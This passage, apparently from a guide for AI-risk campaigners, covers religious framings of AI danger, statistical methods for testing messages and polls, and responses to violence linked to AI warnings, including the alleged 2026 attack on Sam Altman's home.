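Religious speakers can present AI as a moral wrong in several ways, each with its own weak point. No one seems to have compared them in an experiment, so the misreadings in this table are possibilities rather than measured results.

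| Frame | What it warns against | A likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | treating people as data or as replaceable | AI can never outperform people |
| Stewardship | misusing what God has entrusted to us | God wants us to build as much as we can |
| Idolatry | trusting a machine as one should trust God | anyone who uses a chatbot is a sinner |
| Babel | pride and concentrated power | God will stop the builders himself |
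| End times | a false saviour or a final catastrophe | nobody can prevent it, or should try |

Human dignity is the broadest of these. The US bishops' version, in USCCB's *Archbishop Coakley Welcomes Pope Leo XIV’s Encyclical, Magnifica Humanitas*, is that "no technology can replace a child of God". This is a claim about a person's worth, but listeners can easily mistake it for a claim about what machines can do. A preacher could prevent this by adding, "A machine doesn't need a soul to be dangerous."

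Appeals to stewardship work well for rules about how to build AI, but less well for a demand not to build it. Weisenburger traces technology to "our God-given creativity", and in Jesus's parable of the talents, the master punishes the servant who was afraid and buried the money entrusted to him. An AI enthusiast could use the same parable to argue for building AI.

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, as Perrigo quotes it, applies the word "idolatry" to substituting God for "an artifact of human making". The frame fits people who ask a chatbot for spiritual guidance, and executives who promise that AI will save the world. Applied more widely, it may offend, since two-thirds of practising Christians think AI improves their lives. The comparison is also imperfect, because the idols of the Psalms are powerless and have mouths that can't speak. *Antiqua et Nova* notes that AI does speak, or at least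 seems to, which may make it more seductive. A secular government can't pass a law against idolatry, so messages that use this frame also need a demand that a government can act on.

Leo pairs Babel with the story of Nehemiah, who gets the people of Jerusalem to rebuild their walls together, to contrast two ways of building. A preacher who tells only the Babel story turns it into a warning against building at all. Babel is also awkward for anyone who wants a worldwide treaty. The builders in Genesis were a single people with one language, and God scattered them, so some conservative Christians read the story as a warning against world government.

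### "God is in control"

Some believers may think that God would not let AI destroy humanity. The best evidence on how this belief affects people comes from research on climate change. *Telling Americans God is In Control of Earth's Future Saps Their Concern*, the researchers' own summary of their work, describes a survey and an experiment. In the survey of more than 5,300 Americans, people who agreed more strongly that "God would not allow humans to destroy the Earth" were less concerned about climate change, even after the researchers adjusted for politics and religion.

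The researchers also ran an experiment with over 3,300 US adults to test whether the belief causes the lack of concern. They randomly assigned people to read one of two invented articles or none. One article reported a consensus among religious scholars that God, not humanity, controls Earth's future. The other reported a consensus that humanity, not God, controls it. Compared with people who read that humans are in control, those who read that God is in control were less likely to consider climate change a major problem, want policies against it or request information about it from a government agency.

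The title makes the result sound simpler than it is. The experiment compared two articles that pushed in opposite directions, and the researchers report that the one about human control had the stronger effect. The result is therefore at least as much evidence that stressing human responsibility raises concern as that stressing God's control lowers it. The summary doesn't give the size of either effect. Both articles also presented control as belonging to either God or humanity, whereas many believers think God rules the world and still holds people responsible for what they do.

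Nobody has repeated this with AI, but it suggests two precautions. One is to talk about human responsibility early. The other concerns the choice of harm. "Everyone dies" contradicts what many Christians believe about God's plan, so they may reject it before they get to the evidence. "Millions could die" doesn't, because believers already know that God has permitted wars and plagues. A speaker who truly expects extinction can begin there, as long as the larger fear comes out too. An invented example for a church might be:

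> God holds us responsible for what we make. Companies are trying to build AI that is smarter than any person, and they don't yet know how to control it. Millions of people could die if they get it wrong. Our leaders should stop this work until the companies can show that the AI is safe.

An atheist campaigner can't honestly say the first sentence. The climate study also recommends religious insiders as messengers, and cites a campaign against hookworm in the American South around 1900 that relied on religious leaders to convince rural people. This evidence is anecdotal, but it agrees with common sense.

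### The Antichrist, on both sides

In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 39% of US adults and 63% of evangelical Protestants said that humanity was living in the end times. Warnings about the end of the world might seem well suited to Christians who believe this. In the online discussion mentioned earlier, someone proposed reaching them by presenting AI as the Antichrist, the deceiver whom many Christians expect before Christ returns.

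The Christians who replied to the proposal advised against it. The one who objected to manipulation, raised as an evangelical and now a Catholic, wrote that hearing about AI risk this way would have made them less likely to take it seriously. They said it sounded like a conspiracy theory, and that many evangelicals have learned to distrust people who match the Book of Revelation to the news and then ask for something. Another pointed out that Christians who study the end times expect a battle with a personal Satan, whereas a killer AI would be an impersonal force, more like a meteor. The person who made the proposal thanked them and promised to consider dropping it. These few comments came from Christians who already knew about AI risk, so they can't show how evangelicals in general would react, but they give good reasons for caution.

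Opponents can also turn the frame around. In private lectures in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025, the investor Peter Thiel argued that the Antichrist would come to power by talking constantly about catastrophe and offering to prevent it. He saw the danger as a world government that promises "peace and safety" and stops science to provide them. According to press reports of leaked recordings, Thiel named Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky as the sort of person he had in mind. Thiel has invested heavily in AI, but he also seems to have held a version of this view for years.

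Thiel takes "peace and safety" from chapter 5 of Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, where people say those words just before destruction comes. At the launch of the encyclical, Leo quoted a verse three lines later to urge people to stay awake to the dangers of AI. No one can check either reading against evidence about AI, so campaigners who bring in the Antichrist may end up arguing about who he is.

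## Testing a message before release

Before a campaign prints a slogan or buys an advertisement, it can test how people understand the message and whether it persuades them. Interviews and focus groups are good for discovering misreadings. To show that a message changed anyone's mind, a campaign needs an experiment with a comparison group and usually thousands of participants.

### Interviews in which people say the message back

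In the simplest test, an interviewer shows someone the draft, takes it away and asks what it said. The interviewer can also ask who would have to do what, and when any demand it makes would end. Asking whether the draft was clear is much less useful, because people who have misunderstood a message often think it was clear.

Twenty interviews will expose most common misreadings. If 10% of the audience would misread a warning in a particular way, the chance that at least one of 20 people does so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. With five interviews, it is 41%. But interviews can't show how common a misreading is. If 2 people out of 20 think a proposed ban covers every chatbot, the true share could be from about 1% to 32%.

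In 50 short interviews for its work on AI bias, the FrameWorks Institute tested metaphors comparing AI to steroids, a telescope and a rigged game. It also asked 250 people to define AI in their own words, then showed each person one of five definitions. Only 21% said their understanding had changed.

Researchers can also collect answers in people's own words on a larger scale. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 US adults spoke their answers into a microphone, and the firm transcribed and sorted them. The firm asked how people felt about AI, but a campaign could use the same method to ask people what they understood from a message.

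### Focus groups with dials

A dial test scores every moment of a script, so it can show which passage lost the audience. That is how Engagious learned to drop the claim that AI makes people dumber. The firm also tested a script for the other side. Participants doubted many of its promises about health, food and the economy, and did not accept that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Testing an opponent's script is useful because real audiences will hear both sides.

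The discussion that accompanies dial testing also brings out objections that a campaign will have to answer. Some conservative men worried that US rules would do nothing to restrain China, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement. Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

Dials measure how people react while they listen, which may differ from how they feel afterwards. A passage about mass death could score badly because it is unpleasant but still change people's minds. Without a comparison group that hears a different script, a researcher can't tell how much of any change came from the message.

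### Best-worst scoring

In best-worst scoring, also called MaxDiff, people pick the best and worst of a few messages. This avoids a common problem with rating scales, where people give high marks to nearly everything. Trippenbach and colleagues used this method for their ranking, which put jobs first and extinction last.

Their 1,063 participants answered 15 questions each, which makes 15,945 questions. Each question showed 4 of the 18 messages, so each message appeared about 15,945 × 4 ÷ 18 = 3,543 times. The simplest score for a message is:

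score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) ÷ times shown

Suppose people chose one message as best 1,300 times and as worst 600 times. Its score is (1,300 − 600) ÷ 3,543, or about 0.20. Scores can range from −1 to 1. If people chose at random, they would pick each message as best about a quarter of the time and as worst about as often, so each would score about zero.

Such a ranking can't show whether any of the messages work. Every question produces exactly one "best" and one "worst", so the scores of all 18 messages average about zero however good or bad the messages are. The scores could stay the same if every message became twice as persuasive, and one message would still come first if all 18 were useless. Researchers often replace this simple score with a more complicated statistical model, but its results are also relative unless researchers add a separate question about whether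 each message would move people at all.

People are also poor judges of what persuades them. In 2018 Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had measured both perceived and actual persuasiveness. The message people rated as more persuasive was in fact more persuasive in only 58% of pairs, which was not significantly better than chance.

People who rate a message highly also tend to agree with it afterwards, as defenders of ratings point out, but this correlation doesn't show which of two warnings works better. Existing views can produce a strong correlation between ratings and support, because someone who already fears AI will probably rate every warning highly and support every ban, while an enthusiast will do neither.

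### Randomised experiments

In a randomised experiment, a computer randomly assigns each participant to read the message or not, and then everyone answers the same questions. The groups differ beforehand only by chance, so if their answers differ by more than chance would plausibly produce, the message probably caused the difference.

To learn whether a new message is worth switching to, a campaign has to compare it with the message it already uses, because a comparison with people who read nothing shows only whether the new message has any effect. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* describes tests of COVID-19 messages that had done well in ratings. Four messages made people more willing to follow health guidelines than no message did, but none consistently beat a standard public health message.

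The number of participants depends mainly on the size of the effect the campaign wants to detect. For a yes-or-no question, the number needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share who support the demand without the message and p₂ is the share who support it with the message. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For a rise from 50% to 55%:

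n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,560

The campaign therefore needs about 3,120 people to test one message against no message. Halving the effect roughly quadruples that number.

| Support rises from 50% to | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 52.5% | 6,260 |
| 55% | 1,560 |
| 60% | 384 |
| 70% | 90 |

Campaigners should expect effects towards the top of the table. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reviewed pooled research on choices between two versions of a message. The typical difference in persuasiveness was a correlation of about 0.10, roughly the gap between 45% and 55% support. The version that worked better on average also couldn't be relied on to work better the next time, so published advice about wording is a poor substitute for testing one's own message.

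Expert opinion isn't a good substitute for testing. *Politicizing mask-wearing* reports that 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople tried to predict the effects of seven messages about face masks. Their predictions were correlated with the results, and the academics and practitioners did better than the laypeople, but all three groups overestimated the size of the effects.

Even a well-run experiment tests a message under more favorable conditions than real life. FrameWorks kept each message on the screen for at least 30 seconds, much longer than most people spend on a placard or a post. A null result under those conditions counts against the message, but a positive result doesn't show that it would work on someone scrolling past it.

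### Twenty messages and one winner

Suppose a campaign tests twenty messages, none of which has any effect. Each still has a 5% chance of producing a statistically significant result. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Half of these flukes will make a message look harmful, but the chance that at least one message will look significantly helpful is still 40%. If the campaign then announces only that message's result, it will be reporting a fluke.

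The winning message's measured effect will also be too large. With 200 people in each group and support at 50%, the best of twenty messages that have no effect will appear to raise support by about 6.6 percentage points on average. With 1,560 in each group, this false gain falls to about 2.4 points. The winner's effect is also overestimated when some of the messages do work, because the winner is usually a message that works and also benefited from chance.

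The COVID-19 researchers first found that an appeal to reciprocity looked better than the standard message. When they repeated the experiment about two weeks later under nearly identical conditions, the advantage was no longer significant. They thought the earlier result might have been a false positive, though opinions about the pandemic could also have hardened in the meantime.

The best precaution is to test the winning message again on new people. A campaign can also require stronger evidence in the first test by dividing the 5% significance threshold by the number of messages. With twenty messages, the threshold becomes 0.25%, and detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes almost 3,000 people per group instead of 1,560. Either way, the campaign should say how many messages it tested when it publishes the result.

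### Asking again after some weeks

Participants in message tests usually answer within minutes of reading, so a large effect may be gone by the end of the week. In 2011 Alan Gerber and colleagues reported that television advertisements for a Texas governor strongly affected voters' preferences, but the effects soon disappeared. Longer arguments may have more lasting effects. In 2018 Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby found that newspaper opinion articles still had clear effects on readers' views a month later.

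A follow-up means asking everyone the same questions again, including the people who saw no message. It needs a larger starting sample because some people won't come back. If 30% drop out, a campaign that needs 1,560 people per group at the end has to start with about 2,230. If a 5-point effect has faded to 2.5 points, detecting it takes 6,260 people per group at the end. A campaign that can't afford a follow-up can still report the effect it measured, as long as it says the effect was immediate.

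A high dropout rate also makes the comparison less reliable. If some readers refuse the second survey because the message annoyed them, the remaining responses will make it look more persuasive than it was.

### A test for takeaways

Everything since the interviews has been about persuasion. Testing accuracy requires a different procedure, and it can be much cheaper:

1. Write out the full claim and mark its six parts.
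2. Randomly assign people to read one version of the message, then hide it and ask them to restate it in their own words.
3. Have two scorers, who don't know which version each person read, mark every part of the full claim as right, wrong or missing. They should also note anything the person added.
4. Give each restatement to a second person, who has not seen the message, and ask that person to retell it from memory.
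5. Score the retelling against the same full claim.

Two people are enough for a basic test, since the published retelling chains lost most of their information in the first two steps.

In this invented example, the full claim is the open-letter warning from the section on caveats, which gives a 5% to 20% chance of human extinction by 2100 unless governments ban superintelligence. The short slogan is "Ban superintelligence," and the long one is "Ban superintelligence until scientists agree that we can control it." One hundred people read each slogan, and each reader passes it on to one other person. The table shows how many of each hundred got each part right.

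| Part of the full claim | Short: readers | Short: retellers | Long: readers | Long: retellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 15 | 9 | 12 | 7 |
| Cause | 22 | 12 | 55 | 34 |
| Likelihood | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Date | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Condition | 3 | 1 | 62 | 40 |
| Demand | 70 | 52 | 74 | 58 |
| Average parts right per person | 1.10 | 0.74 | 2.03 | 1.39 |

In this example, people who hear the long slogan second-hand still get a more accurate message than people who read the short one directly. The long slogan loses a third of its conditions when people retell it, but the short one contained almost none. Neither slogan conveys that the harm is extinction, so the campaign would have to say so elsewhere on the page. Likelihood and date score zero because neither slogan mentions them, not because readers missed them.

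A hundred people per group are plenty to detect a difference as large as 3 against 62, but far too few to show which slogan wins more support. If 48 of the people who read the short slogan and 45 of those who read the long one supported the ban, the campaign still wouldn't know whether the condition reduces support.

A language model can do much of the tedious work of scoring hundreds of restatements. But *Measuring complex constructs in large-scale text with computational social mixed methods* warns that small changes in the instructions can change how a model classifies text, so the campaign should settle the instructions before scoring begins and have people score a sample to check the results. Participants who have agreed to retell a message will also probably take more care than someone repeating it in conversation at work.

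### Language models as a simulated audience

A campaign can also ask a language model how the public would react to a message. This takes minutes and costs very little, so some campaigns will be tempted to skip testing it on people.

The best evidence for simulated audiences comes from *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4 simulated the participants in 70 US survey experiments that measured 469 effects. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, including in studies that were not public when the model was trained. An earlier version of the paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. However, GPT-4 consistently overestimated the size of the effects, and its correlations were lower for a second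 set of 15 very large studies. A model that predicts well across many different experiments also may not be able to rank twenty versions of the same warning, which probably differ much less from each other.

Models seem to do worse on some of the questions campaigners most want answered. According to *The AI interviewer*, a team led by Cui found that GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions, such as a message working better on one group than on another. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reported 78% accuracy across 276 field experiments, with more trouble on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Whether a moral frame works better on Republicans than on Democrats is a question about both an interaction and an ethical dispute.

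Further training can improve a model's predictions of how people will answer. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on individual answers from past experiments. In studies it had not seen, its predictions were 26% closer to the distribution of human answers than the original model's. The researchers suggest using such models to screen hypotheses, which is a more modest role than replacing participants.

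Newer models are better but still far less accurate than a proper sample. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, asked sixteen models to predict the results of opinion polls. On polls from October and November 2026, after training ended, the models' predictions were as accurate as random samples of between 7 and 49 people. A random sample of 49 has a standard error of about 7 percentage points on an evenly split question, so even the best model's typical error is larger than the 5-point rise a campaign might hope to detect.

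Bang and colleagues tested how well models predict opinion, not how well they predict the effect of messages on opinion, so their results may understate how useful models are for testing messages. A model that overestimates support for a ban by 7 points whichever slogan people read can still predict the difference between the slogans correctly.

Asking several models doesn't help much, because they make the same mistakes. On older surveys, all sixteen models combined were as accurate as a survey of 25 people, while the best one alone matched a survey of 23. When the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time. Showing the best model real results from the same survey helped much more. The results of three other questions raised its accuracy from the equivalent of surveying about 31 people to 38, and the results of half the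 survey raised it to about 50.

van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, recommend combining predictions with human data in a randomised experiment, which can make the estimates more precise without relying on the model to be right. A small campaign could do something simpler. It could use a model to list possible misreadings and cut twenty drafts to four, then test those four on people.

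No published study seems to have checked whether simulated audiences respond to warnings about AI risk as people do. A model can already define superintelligence, so it may not misunderstand a warning in the ways an ordinary reader would. Tests of what readers take away from a message, in particular, still need human readers.

### How the wording of a demand changes its support

Campaigns often use polls to show that the public supports their demand. Small changes to the question can produce very different figures, and the alternative that respondents are offered can affect the result more than the demand itself.

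The clearest recent example is *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), a survey in which 1,007 likely US voters chose between pairs of policies on 10 and 11 June 2026. The institute, which favours regulating AI, designed and ran the survey itself, and its report names no outside sponsor.

| Choice offered | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Ban more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
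| Ban more powerful AI, or require safety measures | 21% | 66% |
| Ban new local data centers, or allow them with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| Ban new local data centers, or allow them with AI rules | 38% | 47% |

Advocates of a ban could truthfully report that 63% chose one, and opponents that only 21% did. The AI Policy Institute reasonably interprets the 63% more as a rejection of having no rules than as a call for prohibition. In the full questions, in the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the ban would apply "for the time being", until research proved more powerful systems safe, so neither figure measures support for a permanent ban.

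Support was highest for statements presented without an alternative. When voters only had to agree or disagree, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. This proposal is similar to the ban that 21% chose over safety measures. A voter can think companies should hold back without wanting a law, but much of the gap probably comes from the format, since people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements when given no reason not to.

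Another statement, with 84% agreement, combined a claim that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI with a demand that Congress address it. Someone who doubts the risk but wants Congress to look into it cannot answer accurately.

Several of the institute's policy questions give arguments from supporters and critics, and support in those ranged from 55% for shared international safety standards to 71% for compulsory testing before release. But the questions about banning more powerful AI only describe the two options, without an argument against either, so the institute is too generous in describing most of its policy questions as setting each option against its strongest objection. The institute also says support for federal oversight held up across eight framings, at 59% to 78%. Those questions differed in policy as well as wording, so the range can't show the effect of wording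 alone.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a university center that doesn't campaign on AI, had already found that 65% of respondents said the government had done too little, so the institute didn't invent the public's wish for regulation. Wording most affects which rules people want and how strict they want them to be.

Polls on the 2023 pause letter differed less, but the reason is harder to identify. YouGov, a commercial polling company, found 58% to 61% in favour of a pause and 19% to 23% against, depending on the version of the question. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, polled 2,444 US adults that April and estimated 51% in favour and 25% against. One YouGov version mentioned more than 1,000 signatories, while the Rethink Priorities question referred only to "some" technology leaders and added that others disagreed. Rethink Priorities suggested that its more neutral wording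 might explain the lower support.

Mentioning disagreement in the question can't alone explain the gap between the two organisations' results, because one of YouGov's versions also included a statement of opposition and 60% of respondents were still in favour. Differences in how the organisations recruited and weighted their samples may also have contributed. Only a poll that randomly assigned people to one wording or the other, with everything else the same, could show whether the wording caused the gap.

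An honest summary of a poll includes the alternative and the pollster. For the ban on more powerful AI, it could be:

In a June 2026 survey by a group that favours AI regulation, 63% of likely voters preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, but only 21% preferred the ban to compulsory safety measures.

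## Responding when a message is misread or blamed

Even a well-tested warning will sometimes come back in a form its writer never intended. The right response depends on how that happened.

| What happened | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Someone honestly misunderstood | A reader thinks the 2023 pause letter would have stopped all AI research | Restate the claim with the missing limit in the main sentence |
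| An opponent caricatured it | "If you believed that, you would be bombing data centers" | Answer once, for the people watching |
| A supporter drew an extreme conclusion | A reader decides that the danger justifies killing an executive | Reject the conclusion where supporters will see it, and talk to the person |
| The claim was wrong | A forecast date passes and nothing happens | Withdraw it openly, in front of the audience that heard it |

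Campaigners can easily mistake an extreme conclusion for a misunderstanding of their warning. A supporter who favours violence may have understood the warning fully but added a premise, such as that killing one person would delay AI. Restating the warning more clearly does not address that premise.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 3:30 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It started a small fire on a gate and injured nobody. Federal prosecutors say the attacker was Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. In *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office alleges that he travelled there to kill Altman, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and said he would burn it down and kill anyone inside. Police say they found kerosene and a document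 called "Your Last Warning", which advocated killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses.

No court has decided whether he did this or why. Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that the state charges, which include attempted murder, carry 19 years to life in prison. He also faces federal explosives and firearm charges. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his lawyer said in July he had been suffering from acute psychosis, and that a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. No report of a verdict seems to have appeared by early December. It also isn't settled that he acted alone, because Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reports that police were looking for a young woman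 who had called his hotel to request a late checkout.

The suspect had clearly come across warnings about AI. A Substack account in his name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) confirms that he joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, but says he had no role in the group and attended no events. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, quotes one message from December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Duffy, in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, adds that he had talked with podcast hosts about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to the man charged with killing the head of UnitedHealthcare.

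### Who blamed the warnings

Within a week, several people had connected the attack to talk of extinction. The best known was Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs. Angelo (2026) quotes him in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better* as saying that some of the ideas people put out about AI "do have consequences." Lehane said "doomers" had a "very, very negative and dark view of humanity", but he also complained about people who promise that AI will give everyone a beachside home.

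Jason Wolfe of OpenAI publicly objected to lumping all critics of AI together as "doomers". According to Duffy, Wolfe softened his objection after reading Lehane's full remarks, so Lehane may himself have been misunderstood in good faith.

Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser, was blunter. The Verge quotes him as telling "the doomers" to look at "what they have helped incite", and calling the attack the logical outcome of "If we build it everyone dies". He misquoted the title, which is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If *anyone* who builds superintelligence will kill everyone, killing the head of one company doesn't remove the danger, because all the others are still free to build it.

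Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, made a more careful charge. She told Goldman that Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, had never advocated violence, but that apocalyptic language can radicalise anxious young people "even without explicit calls for violence". Pointing out that the warnings never told anyone to attack doesn't refute this charge.

Altman's reaction was mixed. KQED's *Man Who Attacked Sam Altman's House Threatened to Kill Other Tech CEOs* quotes him as writing that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives", apparently referring to a critical magazine profile of him. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* reports that he also called fear of AI "justified". He had signed the 2023 extinction statement, so if merely saying that AI could kill everyone incites violence, he shares the blame.

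The accused groups replied that they had always opposed violence and that critics were exploiting the attack. Nate Soares, co-author of the book, rejected the idea that talk of extinction is itself incitement, writing, "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups campaigning against AI.

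### Testing the causal claim

Showing that warnings contributed to this attack would require showing that it would have been less likely without them. What the suspect read and wrote doesn't show this. He may have joined the PauseAI server because he was already alarmed, and someone in a psychotic state can build a delusion out of whatever subject is in the news. But mental illness doesn't rule out an influence either, because frightening messages might affect mentally ill people the most. In 2015 Emily Corner and Paul Gill reported that about a third of 119 terrorists who acted alone had a history of mental illness, compared with about 3% of those who acted in groups.

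A single attack is also weak evidence about whether warnings raise the risk in general. Suppose that without warnings about extinction there would be one attack on an AI executive every two years on average, and that the warnings double this to one a year. The chance of at least one attack in a given year is 1 − e^(−r), where r is the average number per year, which gives 39% without the warnings and 63% with them. At least one attack in a given year is therefore only 1.6 times as likely if the warnings double the rate, even though a doubling would be very serious.

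Better evidence would compare many places or periods. In a 2021 study, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz did this for attacks on refugees in Germany. Attacks rose more in areas with heavy Facebook use when anti-refugee posts were common, and the link largely disappeared during local internet and Facebook outages. This is good evidence that messages can cause violence without naming a target or a time. "Stochastic terrorism" is the idea that mass messages make violence likely without anyone knowing who will commit it. Critics often call the idea unfalsifiable, which is fair when people apply it to a single attacker, but studies like this one can test it across a population.

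But the German posts expressed hostility to a group of people, and a forecast of extinction doesn't have to. Research on milder language is closer to the AI case. In 2014 Nathan Kalmoe reported that violent metaphors, such as politicians promising to "fight", raised support for political violence mainly among people with aggressive personalities. He measured support for violence in a survey, which is very different from actual violence.

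Nobody seems to have published a study of this kind on AI. Jacob Coxon's posts in September 2026 are a natural starting point, because the audience for extinction warnings grew enormously within days. A researcher with access to police or company records could check whether threats against AI staff rose afterwards, although news of the threats would complicate the comparison.

Anger about AI also has sources other than fear of extinction. Three days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 bullets into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data center, and left a note reading "no data centers". The note expressed a local grievance and did not mention extinction. A campaign that switched to talking about jobs or electricity bills to avoid inflaming anyone might therefore not reduce the danger of violence.

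### What non-violence statements did

A non-violence statement is a disclaimer, and most of the relevant groups had made one long before April. Stop AI called itself non-violent when it announced a sit-in at OpenAI in 2024. PauseAI prohibits violence and rejects all lawbreaking, and Elmore told Goldman that she had expelled Stop AI's two founders over this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the book's other author, had repeatedly condemned unlawful violence over the years.

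Even the people who make such statements don't always follow them. In 2025 Sam Kirchner, one of Stop AI's founders, allegedly assaulted another leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning non-violence. That November, OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers told police he was threatening to murder people there. Stop AI says it removed both founders that year.

Moreno-Gama had also encountered the rule himself. PauseAI's moderators warned him about an ambiguous message. Stop AI says he joined its forum, asked "Will speaking about violence get me banned?", got a firm yes and stopped posting. So at least one disclaimer reached one of the people who most needed to hear it, but it reached him as a rule about what he could say on the forum, and Stop AI lost touch with him.

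This fits poorly with PauseAI's main argument for its own existence. PauseAI says in its statement that frightened people look for ways to act, and that without peaceful movements there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI likewise wants "to give people something other than violence to do". But the suspect had access to petitions, protests and campaigns for two years and, according to PauseAI, joined none of them. One case doesn't refute the argument, since a lawful outlet may have restrained other people without anyone knowing.

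Research on fear gives the argument partial support. According to Kim Witte's theory of fear appeals, people who feel threatened will try to reduce the danger if they see something useful to do. Otherwise they will try to reduce their fear, often by denying the threat. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 248 samples and found that frightening messages worked better when they told people what they could do. Messages without such advice still worked somewhat and didn't backfire. But the studies measured outcomes such as attitudes to vaccination, and none of this shows that a petition prevents violence.

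Besides deleting posts and banning users, a moderator who gets a question about violence could ask privately what the person has in mind, and call the police if the answer contains a target or a plan. In a 2014 study of lone terrorists, Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert found that family or friends knew of the attacker's intention in 64% of cases. Moderators should also preserve the messages. PauseAI says one of its moderators began deleting the suspect's posts as part of a routine ban, then stopped because investigators might need them.

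### Writing a better one

Organizations quickly put out statements after the attack, but mostly in places that journalists and committed supporters read. The Future of Life Institute condemned the attack on its website the same day, and Stop AI posted its statement on X. Most of the people cheering the attack were elsewhere. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Zvi Mowshowitz found the scariest reactions in Instagram comments, from people with no apparent interest in extinction risk.

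Mowshowitz also criticised PauseAI for describing itself as the peaceful path that prevents such attacks. PauseAI was probably sincere, but an opponent could hear it as "support us or expect more of this." *You can't trust violence*, a LessWrong post that argues for non-violence, has a similar flaw. It expresses understanding of why outrage "might provoke a violent response", which gives an angry reader some sympathy.

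Statements also need to give both moral and practical reasons for opposing violence. Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, published after the attack, argues that only international law can stop superintelligence, and that terrorism is not "an instant 'I win' button". Some readers were uneasy that so much of the argument was about whether violence works. The evidence on that is mixed. One reader cites a 2021 meta-analysis of experiments in which people read about protests. Peaceful protests raised support for the cause by 0.25 standard deviations, but violent ones had no clear effect (−0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.12). The sociologist Doug McAdam told Duffy that a movement's radical fringe can even make its moderates more credible, a point that a campaign would have trouble answering if it opposed murder only because it fails.

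The practical reason still matters for the few people who are tempted. Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky's comparison, killing puppies in the hope of curing a child's cancer, doesn't match an attacker's probable belief that removing Altman would slow the race. A better disclaimer would say that Altman's colleagues and competitors would carry on.

"We oppose all violence" is inaccurate for anyone who wants a treaty backed by force. In *Time* in 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, and critics have accused him ever since of calling for violence. Shapira, who hosts debates about AI risk, distinguishes lawless violence, which he rejects, from force that governments use as a last resort against someone who breaks an established rule. Readers can reasonably find Yudkowsky's proposal alarming, but it is about what states should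 do, and a disclaimer that hides it will look dishonest when someone finds the article.

### "Doomer" as a counter-slogan

In the 2000s, "doomer" usually meant someone who expected oil shortages to bring down industrial society. Opponents of AI warnings now use it for anyone who fears a catastrophe from AI. It works well as a slogan because it describes a temperament, which gives its target no claim to rebut. It also groups Hinton with Yudkowsky, who is far more certain of disaster, and people who want safety tests with people who want a ban. Shapira and some others call themselves doomers, which may make the word somewhat less insulting but accepts the grouping.

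The Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a *Washington Post* report, describes how political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump accuse "doomers" of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. The phrase echoes President Eisenhower's "military-industrial complex" and suggests that funders manufactured the fear of AI.

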